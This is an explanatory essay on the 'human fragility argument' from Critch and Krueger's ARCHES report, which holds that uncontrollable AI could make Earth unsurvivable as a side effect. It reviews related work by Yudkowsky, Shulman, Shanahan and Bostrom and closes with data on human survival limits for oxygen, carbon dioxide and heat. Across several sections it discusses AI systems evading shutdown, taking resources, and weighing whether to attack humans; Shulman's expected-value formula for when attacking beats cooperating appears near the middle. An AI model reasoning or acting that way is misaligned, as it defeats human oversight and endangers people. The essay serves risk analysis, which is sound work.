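# Compounding environmental change from AI as a route to human extinction

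## What does the argument claim?

According to the human fragility argument, artificial intelligence could cause human extinction as a side effect, without attacking anybody. The reasoning is that people can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, and that a powerful enough AI technology, changing the whole Earth in ways nobody could stop, would probably push the planet out of that range unless somebody had taken care to prevent it.

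Andrew Critch and David Krueger gave the argument its name and usual wording in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The report mostly surveys twenty-nine directions for technical research, and the argument takes up about two pages near the front. They did not present the argument as new, and credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, Murray Shanahan and Nick Bostrom with arguing for the same conclusion.

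In the human fragility argument, people die because the air, water, temperature or food supply has changed. Press accounts of AI and extinction mostly describe other dangers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and systems that evade attempts to shut them down. Pollution is a closer comparison, and Critch and Krueger make it themselves. Countries keep emitting carbon for local economic reasons, although the combined effect may be dangerous to all of them.

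*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of possible causes of extinction, describes a similar scenario in which an AI with superhuman planning ability modifies the Earth's environment on a large scale, indifferent to whether people survive. Critch and Krueger wanted to assume less about the AI, so they introduced their own term.

### Prepotent AI

"Prepotent" is a rare English word for very powerful or predominant. Critch and Krueger apply it to an AI system or technology whose deployment would transform humanity's habitat, at present the Earth, in a manner that meets two conditions:

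- The transformation is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, the agricultural and industrial revolutions included.
- No group of people then living could stop or reverse it, even if every one of them agreed that it should end. Altering the form of the transformation does not count as stopping it.

A technology can meet the first condition but not the second. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch gave the example of an AI door-to-door salesman that covers every roof with cheap solar panels, ends the need for fossil fuels and so changes geopolitics. If everybody agreed to stop answering the door, the change would stop. He thought humanity could probably even give up electricity if it had to, though with great difficulty. He took that difficulty as a hint of how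 AI might become unstoppable, by becoming so much a part of daily life that nobody could remove it.

Prepotence is defined differently from superintelligence, the more familiar starting point for worries about AI. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. Critch and Krueger accept that superintelligence would plausibly be enough to threaten the species, but they deny that it is necessary, and they list three narrower capacities that might each make AI prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the world's scientists, engineers and industry at research and production. The second is speed of replication. A virus, for example, can destroy a large organism without general intelligence by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond. The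 third is enough social skill to persuade nations to hand over control of their resources. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch called the replication scenario less plausible than the technological autonomy scenario, though he held no strong view on it.

Prepotent AI can consist of many machines with different purposes. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" to mean any collection of automated decision-making units, whether they cooperate or compete and regardless of who built them. One of their examples is an economy of autonomous companies that mine, manufacture and trade with each other until they can expand without human workers or customers. Such an economy could be prepotent as a whole even though nobody had designed it.

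The argument does not require malice either. Most of the routes to disaster in their classification are failures of coordination, recognition or security. They also imagine a military or terrorist group building such a technology on purpose, but even that group hopes to control it and use it to threaten its enemies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic behaviour does not imply a malevolent intention, and that what matters is what a system can do, what it is permitted to do and which safeguards surround it.

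### Unsurvivable conditions and extinction

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "unsurvivable" if its deployment would bring about conditions under which the human species cannot survive. Their report mostly uses the term "misaligned prepotent AI" instead. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he thought "unsurvivable" was the better word, but that they used the other term because some early readers preferred it. In his example, if a technology becomes unsurvivable in 2085, the people alive that year are doomed, whether or not they die soon.

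Critch and Krueger distinguish three kinds of event by what people can still do afterwards. Transformative AI brings a global change that people may still be able to reverse. Prepotent AI brings a change they can no longer stop but might still be able to steer. With unsurvivable AI, they can no longer prevent extinction. The human fragility argument is about how likely prepotent AI is to also be unsurvivable.

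Critch and Krueger acknowledge two gaps in the definition. If one system builds a second, and the second ruins the planet, it is unclear whether the first "brought about" the result. They leave that question open. They also set aside the case where people die out on a planet that was habitable throughout, because at every point they failed to use an available means of rescue.

Extinction in this argument means the end of the human species, which is much more than the end of civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Human attempts to understand the threat and respond to it would also have to fail. He calls this "a very high bar", even for several disasters in combination. For example, he cites an estimate that more than five billion people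 could die after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States, but still judges such a war unlikely to cause extinction directly.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation, although many of them may still be alive. They argue that a global disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies, because populations are scattered and live in different circumstances. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain separately why survival and adaptation would fail. A RAND scientist writing in Scientific American about AI and extinction set the same standard for his team, which refused to count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

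"Doom", as Axios notes, means extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society to others. Bostrom's term "existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential. Critch uses the term only for extinction. The blogger jbkjr, in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, considers this an advantage, because people can argue for a long time about which futures are as bad as extinction, but much less about what extinction is. Critch and Krueger focus on extinction for a similar reason, which is that survival is concrete and nearly everybody agrees that it matters. Limiting the claim to extinction makes it harder to prove, since AI-driven climate damage that killed 90% of people would not confirm it if the rest could survive.

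### The argument step by step

Critch and Krueger wrote the argument as continuous prose. In numbered steps it comes to this:

1. Human survival has many narrow prerequisites. Among them are oxygen in the air, liquid water, tolerable temperature, pressure and radiation, complex digestible food, and the absence of many compounds that would poison what people breathe or drink.
2. Machines tolerate a far wider range of conditions. Engineers can already design them to work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can go only if machines keep them alive.
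3. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the Earth on a global scale and in a manner that people can neither stop nor reverse.
4. Many such changes, if they compound over time, would end by violating one of the prerequisites.
5. Each particular pathway to an unsurvivable Earth is unlikely, but because there are so many prerequisites, the chance that at least one pathway is taken is much higher.
6. So prepotent AI, deployed without any effort to make it safe for people, would probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

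The second step's role in the argument is largely implicit. It is probably meant to rule out a natural limit on environmental damage. If machines needed the same air and temperatures as people, an industry that spoiled those conditions would damage itself first. Machines that can work on Mars would not face that limit.

The third step is true by definition, but it is an open question whether anyone could build AI that fits the definition. Critch and Krueger answer "probably yes", because they see no reason why evolution would have made humans the most capable possible controllers of their surroundings.

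The fourth step is that the changes accumulate over time. The first changes might leave the planet habitable, but a process that adds a little heat or toxic compound each year will eventually cross a limit if nothing halts it, and according to the third step, people cannot. The argument includes no estimate of how fast this would happen. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch said only that many ways of destroying the Earth play out over years, unlike a car accident.

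The fifth step contains no figures either, for any single pathway or for all of them together. It is also weaker than the conclusion that follows it. If each pathway has a tiny chance, a "much higher" chance of at least one may still be small, so the fifth step alone does not justify the word "probably" in the sixth.

### Two arguments in one

That support comes from a separate claim that Critch and Krueger make about all the conditions in which the Earth could conceivably end up. They write that an arbitrarily chosen prepotent AI would most likely be unsurvivable, just as an arbitrarily chosen planet would be. When they condense the discussion into a formal thesis, under the heading "The Human Fragility Argument", they keep this claim and leave out pathways, compounding and the list of prerequisites. The thesis opens with "Most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity"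 and goes straight to the conclusion that prepotent AI, without any safety effort, is likely to produce one of those states.

Critch also argued in the Future of Life Institute interview that few of the Earth's possible states are survivable. He compared the conditions on Earth to knobs, and said that turning up the amount of almost any chemical element on the planet would kill people. For humans to survive, prepotent AI would have to pass through a "keyhole" of futures in which all of these settings stay within bounds.

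Both counts depend on the narrowness of human needs, but evidence for or against one does not carry over to the other. The count of pathways starts from the Earth as it is and asks how many ways lead from there to disaster, while the count of states asks what share of all possible Earths would support people. Suppose that AI could only ever shift the Earth a little from its present state. Frozen, airless and waterless Earths would then be irrelevant, and the count of states would prove nothing, yet one of a hundred small changes might still be fatal. Now suppose instead that the hundred pathways all depend on a single condition, such as whether anybody limits industrial waste. Either all of them would be possible or none would, so their number would add hardly anything to the danger. The count of states could still hold, provided that AI really did put the planet into something like an arbitrary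 condition.

### What Critch and Krueger do not claim

The argument is conditional throughout. Critch and Krueger say in their preface that they are not trying to show that extinction from AI is likely, and they point out that people could agree never to build prepotent AI. They ask why anyone would take the risk when AI that people can stop might also be highly beneficial. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that he had not wanted to divide readers by their estimates of the danger, since someone who puts it at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent can both think the problem worth working on.

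In notation that is not in the original, let P(D) be the probability that prepotent AI is deployed, and P(U | D, e) the probability that the result is unsurvivable if it is deployed, given the effort e that people put into safety. If no other source of danger is considered, the overall risk is P(D) × P(U | D, e). The human fragility argument concerns only the second factor. Critch and Krueger hold that this factor is high when e is zero and falls as the amount and quality of coordinated effort rise. They describe a distribution over the many prepotent technologies that people might deploy, with safety work changing which of them are likely.

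On this argument, extinction is not certain even after prepotent AI has arrived, and efforts to prevent it are not wasted. Critch and Krueger allow that a research community deeply engaged in the problem might manage to hand over control of the Earth and keep it habitable. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gave the example of an unstoppable technology that builds infrastructure for everyone's health and education and looks after people permanently. But he was much more pessimistic there than in the written report. He said that almost all the prepotent AI people could conceivably make would be unsurvivable, and that those who believe otherwise have lost sight of how complicated society is. He then added that perhaps he was the confused one and the task was easy.

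Critch and Krueger decline to say how much effort would be enough, but they mention two bodies of research that point in opposite directions. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" implies that we should expect complex systems with tightly linked parts to fail catastrophically, whereas studies of highly reliable organisations suggest that good management can keep hazardous systems running for decades without incident. The safeguards here would have to hold indefinitely, so decades would not be enough.

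Critch and Krueger end their formal thesis by acknowledging that, "absent a rigorous theory of global human safety", it is difficult to tell how much risk any particular system presents, or how much of it further safety work would remove. Later research has not filled this gap. ÓhÉigeartaigh finds robust probabilities hard to assign for extinction risks in general, because the events are very rare or unprecedented, or involve several interacting dangers. Even without such a theory, Critch told the Future of Life Institute that "human frailty implies don't make prepotent AI". People do not manage environmental conditions perfectly either, but as long as they keep control they can notice a harmful change and gradually reverse it.

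## What did Yudkowsky, Shulman, Shanahan and Bostrom argue?

Critch and Krueger credit Yudkowsky, Shulman, Shanahan and Bostrom in a single sentence, without page numbers. Directly after claiming that some pathway to an unsurvivable Earth is much likelier than any particular one, they say that the four had argued for "this conclusion". They may mean that all four had already added up many separate ways in which the Earth could become unsurvivable, or only that the four had argued that very powerful AI would threaten the species unless people made it safe.

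The two readings require different evidence. Adding up pathways requires evidence that there are many and that they do not all depend on the same thing, while naming one general cause, such as an AI's indifference to people, requires evidence that this cause is likely and is enough to kill everybody.

### Indifference

Yudkowsky (2006), a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for a book published in 2008. He worried mainly that people would destroy the world by mistake. For example, they might build an AI by accumulating algorithms that happened to work, without understanding the combined result, and believe for no good reason that it would be friendly.

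Yudkowsky first argued that an AI could become very capable very quickly. An AI that can rewrite its own code may get better at rewriting it, so that one improvement leads to others. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, the series dies out (after about 1,700 improvements, by simple arithmetic), but if each triggers 1.0006, the series can keep growing. He admitted that he could not calculate what would really happen, though he thought sudden jumps in intelligence were likely. The compounding in his chapter is in the AI's intelligence, whereas the human fragility argument is about compounding changes to the Earth.

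He then imagined how the AI might gain physical power by working out how proteins fold, having laboratories make proteins to its design, and using them to build molecular machines, which build better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week, and made clear that he was only imagining it. With machines that assemble things atom by atom, which he calls molecular nanotechnology, the AI could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. That would kill everybody unless the AI took account of the effect on living things. It would not have to hate people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

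In Yudkowsky's argument, people die because the AI uses them, and everything around them, as raw material. The argument does not depend on how many things people need. Of the two arguments in Critch and Krueger's report, it is closer to the claim that people could not survive in most possible states of the Earth, because Yudkowsky assumes that an AI rearranging the Earth without regard to people would leave no place for them.

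Yudkowsky's chapter also explains why he did not need to specify a pathway. Someone playing chess against a much stronger player cannot predict the individual moves but can predict who will win. Likewise, he expected a powerful AI that found one route blocked to choose another. Having many routes increases the danger here too, but only because the AI can choose among them, whereas Critch and Krueger's pathways are accidents that no agent selects. The chess comparison supports only the prediction that the AI will achieve its own goal, and people die only if that goal is incompatible with their survival.

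Yudkowsky's example of such a goal was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to treat that happiness as their own reward. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful AI might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces if its training had not taught it to distinguish these from real faces. He compared this to an image classifier that seems to recognise tanks but has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Hibbard objected that the comparison did not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He had by then replaced the proposal with a different design.

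The chapter leaves it unclear how likely all this is. Yudkowsky called absolute power "a conservative engineering assumption", meaning that designers should reject any AI that would do harm if its power were unlimited. That is a sensible design standard, but it does not show that any AI will have such power. It also assumes much more than prepotence does, since an AI could change the Earth irreversibly without being able to rearrange the solar system.

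Yudkowsky himself warned against inferring what an AI will do from what it can do. *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, by Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his example of someone who reasons that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without showing that it would have a motive to bake them. Critch and Krueger partly avoid this mistake, because prepotent AI by definition does transform the Earth. But they still have to explain why the transformation would affect oxygen or temperature, for instance, and their explanation relies on how many different changes are possible.

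### Competition for resources

Stephen Omohundro, another AI researcher, offered a reason why an AI indifferent to people would need so much material. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. They would try to improve themselves, and to express their goals as a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how desirable it is. They would protect this function from alteration and themselves from damage. They would also acquire resources, because energy, matter and computing power are useful for almost any goal. He called these tendencies "drives", although they come from reasoning about means and ends rather than from instinct. Philosophers now usually call the idea instrumental convergence.

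Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked whether these drives would lead an AI to attack people. He thought the danger smaller when the AI might win but could not be confident of it. The AI would then weigh what it could expect to gain by cooperating against what it could expect from an attack that might fail.

In notation that is not Shulman's, let S be the value to the AI of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and C the value of cooperation, and let p be the probability that an attack succeeds. The AI does better by attacking if

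pS + (1 − p)F > C,

which, as long as success is better than failure, is the same as

p > (C − F) / (S − F).

Suppose victory is worth 1 to the AI and defeat is worth 0, and people offer it 1 per cent of the world's resources in return for peace. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the offer is worth 0.01, and attacking has the higher expected value whenever the chance of success is above 1 per cent. If the first 1 per cent of resources instead gives the AI 95 per cent of the value of victory, the offer is worth 0.95, and attacking has the higher expected value only when the chance of success is above 95 per cent.

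Shulman suggested that if nobody can make AI reliably safe, people could still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, and by committing themselves credibly to making cooperation almost as good for the AI as victory. A less powerful AI would then be safer because its attack would be more likely to fail and it would have less reason to try. In a later conference abstract, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman suggested that designers might make early systems averse to risk, because those systems will not yet have learned the concepts they would need to share their designers' preferences. A risk-averse system would tend to prefer a modest but certain share to a gamble on everything.

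This is less reassuring if the AI is already prepotent, because p may then be close to 1, and attacking is the AI's better option unless cooperation gives it almost everything it could use. The AI and people would also have to be able to rely on each other's promises. If the AI's power were growing, each side could expect the other to want different terms later.

A bigger problem with citing Shulman in support of the human fragility argument is that he was writing about deliberate conflict. He wanted AIs to have modest demands in order to remove the motive for a fight. An AI with enough resources may have no reason to attack anybody, but its factories can still poison the air. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, similarly argues that an AI that could achieve everything without killing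 people might not bother to spare them. Modest demands probably do make such side effects smaller, since a system that needs little will build fewer factories.

His comparison also assumes that the AI is something like a rational agent, since otherwise it couldn't compare the expected values of peace and war. Critch and Krueger write that Bostrom's case for superintelligence being unstoppable, including his version of instrumental convergence, seems to make the same assumption, and that they want to put less weight on it. One of their own examples of prepotent AI, an economy of automated companies, might have no common utility function for people to satisfy.

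Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, wrote *The Technological Singularity* (2015) as an introduction for general readers. According to secondary accounts, he largely follows Omohundro and Bostrom in arguing that a superintelligence with an ordinary goal would find it useful to gather resources and prevent interference, and that people could die as a result. The usual example, which Bostrom devised, is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into paperclips and paperclip factories. If those accounts are right, Shanahan supports the claim that an AI could destroy people without malice, because it would compete with them for resources.

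### Repeated draws

Critch and Krueger cite a 2018 work by Bostrom, probably the working paper version of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2019. The paper is not mainly about AI. Bostrom compared human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, in which each ball is a possible idea or invention. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributed to luck rather than careful policy, and they cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

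Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. Making one requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew in advance that it would be so difficult. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept the secret forever or confiscated all the glass, and eventually somebody would have destroyed a city.

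The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by individuals or small groups, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Bostrom considered it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

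Bostrom set the threshold for devastation far below extinction, at anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade. He mentioned that the hypothesis could be restricted to existential catastrophes, but he did not need that version, since his main question was whether the danger could justify much more surveillance and global government. A disaster that only just met his threshold would leave 85 per cent of people alive, so an argument that devastation is likely gives little support to the claim that extinction is likely.

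Yudkowsky's chapter uses a similar analogy, with playing cards. He imagined a world in which a single AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, and in which nobody could stop researchers from building one AI after another. He observed that anyone who keeps dealing from a deck will eventually deal the ace of clubs. He was glad to think this combination unlikely. In both his analogy and Bostrom's urn, repetition turns a small danger into a large one, which is also how Critch and Krueger's pathways are supposed to work. But the repeated event in these analogies is inventing a technology or building an AI, and perhaps only one of those inventions could kill people, and in only one way. Critch and Krueger start from one technology that people have already deployed, and count the ways it could ruin people's surroundings.

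One serious objection to the urn is that the balls do not have fixed colours. How dangerous an invention is depends on what else people have invented and how they govern themselves. A new pathogen is much less dangerous to a society that already has a vaccine, and research produces defences as well as weapons. If so, drawing more balls can make earlier ones safer, and the chance of disaster need not rise with each draw.

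Bostrom answered that a period of vulnerability begins with the dangerous discovery and ends when protection becomes affordable, which he suggested may never happen for nuclear weapons. Defences can also arrive late. Yudkowsky noted that people had guns for centuries before they had bulletproof vests, and used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. Bostrom's answer is good, but it makes the urn metaphor less simple, because the danger now depends on the order of the inventions and the time between them. The objection is weaker for prepotent AI, since a defence would have to exist before anyone deployed the AI.

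### Many slightly harmful acts

Bostrom distinguished four types of vulnerability. In the "easy nukes" type, individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. In another, powerful states gain so much by striking first that they are likely to do so. In a third, people accidentally devastate civilisation by trying a new technology with a hidden danger. The "worse global warming" type comes closest to the human fragility argument. In it, a great many people or firms each have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating.

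Bostrom illustrated the problem by imagining a climate much more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one. Ordinary use of fossil fuels would then devastate civilisation, although no single user would make much difference. Nobody in this example wants to harm anyone, and a user who gave up fossil fuels alone would lose money without preventing the disaster. Critch and Krueger describe the same problem when they compare the uncoordinated development of AI to carbon emissions.

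In this case, however, the harm itself adds up, whereas Critch and Krueger add up the chances of different disasters. If a million factories each warm the planet by a millionth of a degree, together they warm it by one degree, without any chance event. The example does support Critch and Krueger's separate claim about compounding, but only for one limit at a time.

Bostrom's typology as a whole is more like a sum over pathways. His argument doesn't need any one of the four types to be likely, because a single black ball of any type would make the hypothesis true. Of the four authors, his reasoning is therefore the closest to Critch and Krueger's reasoning about pathways, but his paper is the furthest from their conclusion because it is not mainly about AI or extinction.

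### One cause behind many pathways

Yudkowsky comes closest to the conclusion, arguing that a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everybody unless it chose its actions with regard to living things. This is the broad reading of what Critch and Krueger attribute to him. Shulman accepted much of the case about very powerful AI but was more hopeful about weaker systems. Both of them, and Shanahan if the secondary accounts are right, trace the danger to the same general cause, an AI that does not value people and competes with them for resources.

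The number of pathways matters much less with a cause of this kind. An AI would violate every survival prerequisite at once if it used up all the matter on Earth, and it would have a reason not to violate any of them if it valued people and understood what they need. The list of prerequisites is more useful for cases in between, where an AI changes the Earth a good deal without consuming it, because the list shows how little an indifferent AI would have to change to kill people.

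The four references are also less independent than they look. Bostrom co-edited the book that includes Yudkowsky's chapter. Shulman was a visiting fellow at the institute where Yudkowsky worked, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The two also wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, on the danger of AI that rapidly improves itself, with Salamon and three others. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. Critch and Krueger cite nobody for the list of physical conditions that people need.

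## What must the Earth provide for people to survive?

Critch and Krueger give no figures for the survival prerequisites they list. Doctors, navies and workplace regulators have measured most of the limits for other purposes. The table shows approximate values for people without special equipment.

| What people need | Usual value | Approximate limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | Partial pressure of 21 kPa at sea level | 11 kPa for permanent settlement; 7 kPa for a few hours after weeks of acclimatisation | Mountain towns, climbers, pressure chambers |
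| Air pressure | 101 kPa at sea level | 6 kPa, at which water boils at body temperature | Physics, accidents in vacuum chambers |
| Little carbon dioxide | 0.04% of the air | 1.5% for some weeks; unconsciousness within minutes at 10% or more | Submarine crews, volunteers, accidents |
| No poisons (for example, carbon monoxide) | Far below 0.001% of the air | 0.1% kills within a few hours | Accidental poisonings |
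| Tolerable heat | Wet-bulb temperature (explained below) up to about 31 °C | 35 °C in theory, lower in many experiments | Physics, climate chambers |
| Low radiation | 2 to 3 millisieverts a year | 4,000 millisieverts at once kills about half of people without treatment | Atomic bombings, accidents |
| Drinking water | 2 to 3 litres a day | Death within about a week, sooner in hot weather | Shipwrecks and other accidents |
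| Food | About 2,100 kilocalories a day, with vitamins, protein and fats | Death after about two months without any | Famines, hunger strikes |

The limit on oxygen is wider than some of the others. Oxygen at sea level could fall by almost half before people had to leave. Tens of thousands of people live in La Rinconada, a mining town in Peru about 5,100 metres above sea level, where each breath contains little more than half the oxygen it would at sea level. Much higher up, even acclimatised people lose weight and weaken until they descend. In 2007 doctors took blood from four climbers a little below the summit of Everest and found about a quarter of the normal oxygen pressure in their arteries. The climbers were conscious and could still walk, but they had spent weeks adapting. Someone taken there straight from sea level would pass out within minutes.

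People also tolerate far more carbon dioxide than the air now contains. In 1953 the US Navy kept 23 men in a submarine for six weeks with 1.5 per cent carbon dioxide in the air, about 35 times the present level. Their breathing and blood chemistry changed, but they could still work. US workplace guidance treats 4 per cent as immediately dangerous. Nobody has tested lifelong exposure to 1 per cent, including during pregnancy and childhood, so the limit for a whole population may well be lower than for fit sailors.

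### The theoretical limit for heat

People have a much smaller margin for heat. A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat, which the body must shed to its surroundings. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body can do this effectively only by sweating, and sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air. Scientists therefore often use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer whose bulb is wrapped in wet cloth and exposed to plenty of moving air. It is the lowest temperature that evaporation can produce in that air. It equals the ordinary air temperature at 100% humidity and is much lower in dry air.

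Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, put the limit for human survival at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin must be cooler, normally 35 °C or less, for heat to flow outwards. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet it is and however strong the wind. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the skin therefore warms, and so does the core. A core temperature of 42 to 43 °C is lethal even for fit people who are used to heat.

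People can store heat for a few hours, so a short peak above the limit is not necessarily fatal. Sherwood and Huber acknowledge that the figure could be off by a degree or two. But the limit is generous, since it applies to someone resting naked in the shade, drenched with water, in a gale.

### Experiments on heat

Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, tested the 35°C threshold in a climate chamber. The volunteers wore T-shirts and shorts and pedalled very gently, to imitate everyday activity, while a swallowed capsule measured their core temperature. After half an hour, the researchers began to raise either the humidity or the air temperature a little every five minutes. Core temperature held steady at first, then began to climb. Beyond that point the heat stress is "uncompensable", meaning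 the body gains heat faster than it can lose it.

In humid air this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.6 °C, and in hotter, drier air at averages between 25.8 and 27.8 °C. No volunteer's limit reached 35 °C. The limit was lower in dry air because the hotter air warmed the volunteers' skin, and they did not sweat more to make up for it. The chamber had no sunshine, which would have lowered the limit, and very little wind, which might have raised it. All the tests took place in Pennsylvania, where people are less used to heat than people in the tropics.

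An uncompensable condition is not immediately fatal. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, measured how fast people heat up on either side of the limit. They raised the humidity in steps to find the limit for each of 12 volunteers, which averaged a wet-bulb temperature of 32.3 °C. The volunteers then spent up to nine hours at about 33.7 °C and, on another occasion, at about 30.9 °C. At 33.7 °C their core temperature kept rising, and the researchers projected that it would reach the level of heat stroke within ten hours. At 30.9 °C it also rose, but so slowly that they projected heat stroke would take more than a day. Popular Science's *The world is heating up. How much can our bodies handle?* reported that the trial had confirmed a limit of 26 to 31 °C, but that range came from earlier experiments, and the average limit in this trial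 was higher.

Cheng, McCahon and colleagues at the University of Sydney exposed young adults to the theoretical limit, a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, after the volunteers had exercised in the heat every day for a week to get used to it. Their preprint, *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, compares three climates at that limit: 38 °C with 81 per cent humidity, 46 °C with 46 per cent, and 54 °C with 26 per cent. According to the trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Exploring how the human body responds to extreme heat* (2024), 12 men and 12 women were to sit in each climate for up to three hours. The researchers stopped a session when a volunteer's core temperature reached 39 °C, and used the last hour's readings to work out when it would have reached 40.5 °C, which they took as heat stroke. Volunteers would have reached that temperature about four hours sooner in the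 hottest, driest climate than in the most humid one. The same wet-bulb temperature can therefore be much more dangerous in one climate than in another.

Other researchers think the experimental limits are too low. *How hot is too hot for people?*, a review, gives an example from one widely used model, in which a lightly dressed young adult indoors begins to overheat at 39.5 °C and 50 per cent humidity. But in *Critical Environmental Limits*, a 2025 preprint, 36 young adults did office tasks for eight hours at 40 °C and 55 per cent humidity, and their core temperature stayed steady. It also stayed steady in four other climates, the hottest at 50 °C.

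Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*, offer an explanation. The body takes hours to settle at a new temperature after the air changes. In the simplest model, the share of the adjustment that it completes in a time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ),

where τ is a time constant. If τ is two hours, which is in the range that the researchers' figures imply, the body completes only 4 per cent of the adjustment in five minutes, but 39 per cent in an hour. When the humidity rises every five minutes, the core temperature lags further and further behind. It may then climb steeply in conditions where it would have levelled off if the researchers had waited. In 26 young adults, the quick method gave a limit about 3.5 °C lower than a slow one with hourly steps, and long exposures to fixed conditions agreed with the slow method.

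In Meade and colleagues' trial, by contrast, volunteers slowly overheated even below the limit given by the step method. The long exposures are better evidence than the quick ones, but so far they involve a few dozen people, nearly all young and healthy. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found lower limits for older people in every climate tested. The model in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* gives survival limits of 21.9 to 33.7 °C wet-bulb for older people and 25.8 to 34.1 °C for younger people, depending on humidity and sunshine.

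This dispute matters a great deal for public health, but much less for the human fragility argument. Even the experiments that found the highest limits do not show that people can stay in wet-bulb temperatures above 35 °C indefinitely, and wet-bulb temperatures in the hottest places already reach about 31 °C. Critch and Krueger are right that the range is narrow, at least for people with no means of cooling themselves.

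### One person's death, famine and extinction

It would take very different amounts of warming to kill an exposed person, ruin farming or end the species. *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (Australian National University, 2026) describes a study that applied a model of the body to six recent heatwaves, including those in Mecca and Bangkok in 2024 and in Phoenix in 2023. The researchers concluded that conditions had been "non-survivable" even though the wet-bulb temperature stayed below 35 °C. According to the University of Sydney's announcement of the same title (2026), the heat regularly passed the deadly threshold for older people in direct sun. Yet all these cities are still inhabited, because most residents could find shade, water or a cooled room, and the worst hours passed.

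Sherwood and Huber's projections also stop well short of extinction. In their climate model, the yearly peak in wet-bulb temperature rises by about 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm less than the rest of the planet. The most humid places would pass the limit if peaks rose by more than 5 °C, which takes about 7 °C of global warming. The most common peak would reach the limit after a rise of 8.5 °C, which takes 11 to 12 °C of global warming. Most people would then live in places where the heat was sometimes intolerable, unless they had moved. Sherwood and Huber say about 10 °C of warming would nearly halve the habitable land, which would still leave an enormous habitable area.

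They also point out that mammals survived a climate about 10 °C warmer than today's, roughly 50 million years ago. Large mammals were much smaller on average then than in later, cooler periods, perhaps because small bodies lose heat more easily. At least part of the Earth therefore remained survivable for mammals in that climate, though those mammals did not depend on farms.

Agriculture could fail while people could still breathe the air and bear the heat. Rice sets little grain if it flowers in humid air much hotter than 35 °C. It can stand more heat in dry air, because evaporation cools the flowers. Wheat and rice would also grow very poorly if carbon dioxide fell to about a third of today's level, a change that people would not feel. Loss of sunlight is the clearest example, because enough dust or smoke in the upper atmosphere could stop most harvests without harming anyone directly.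 The world's grain stores hold only about three or four months' consumption, so most people would starve if harvests failed everywhere for several years.

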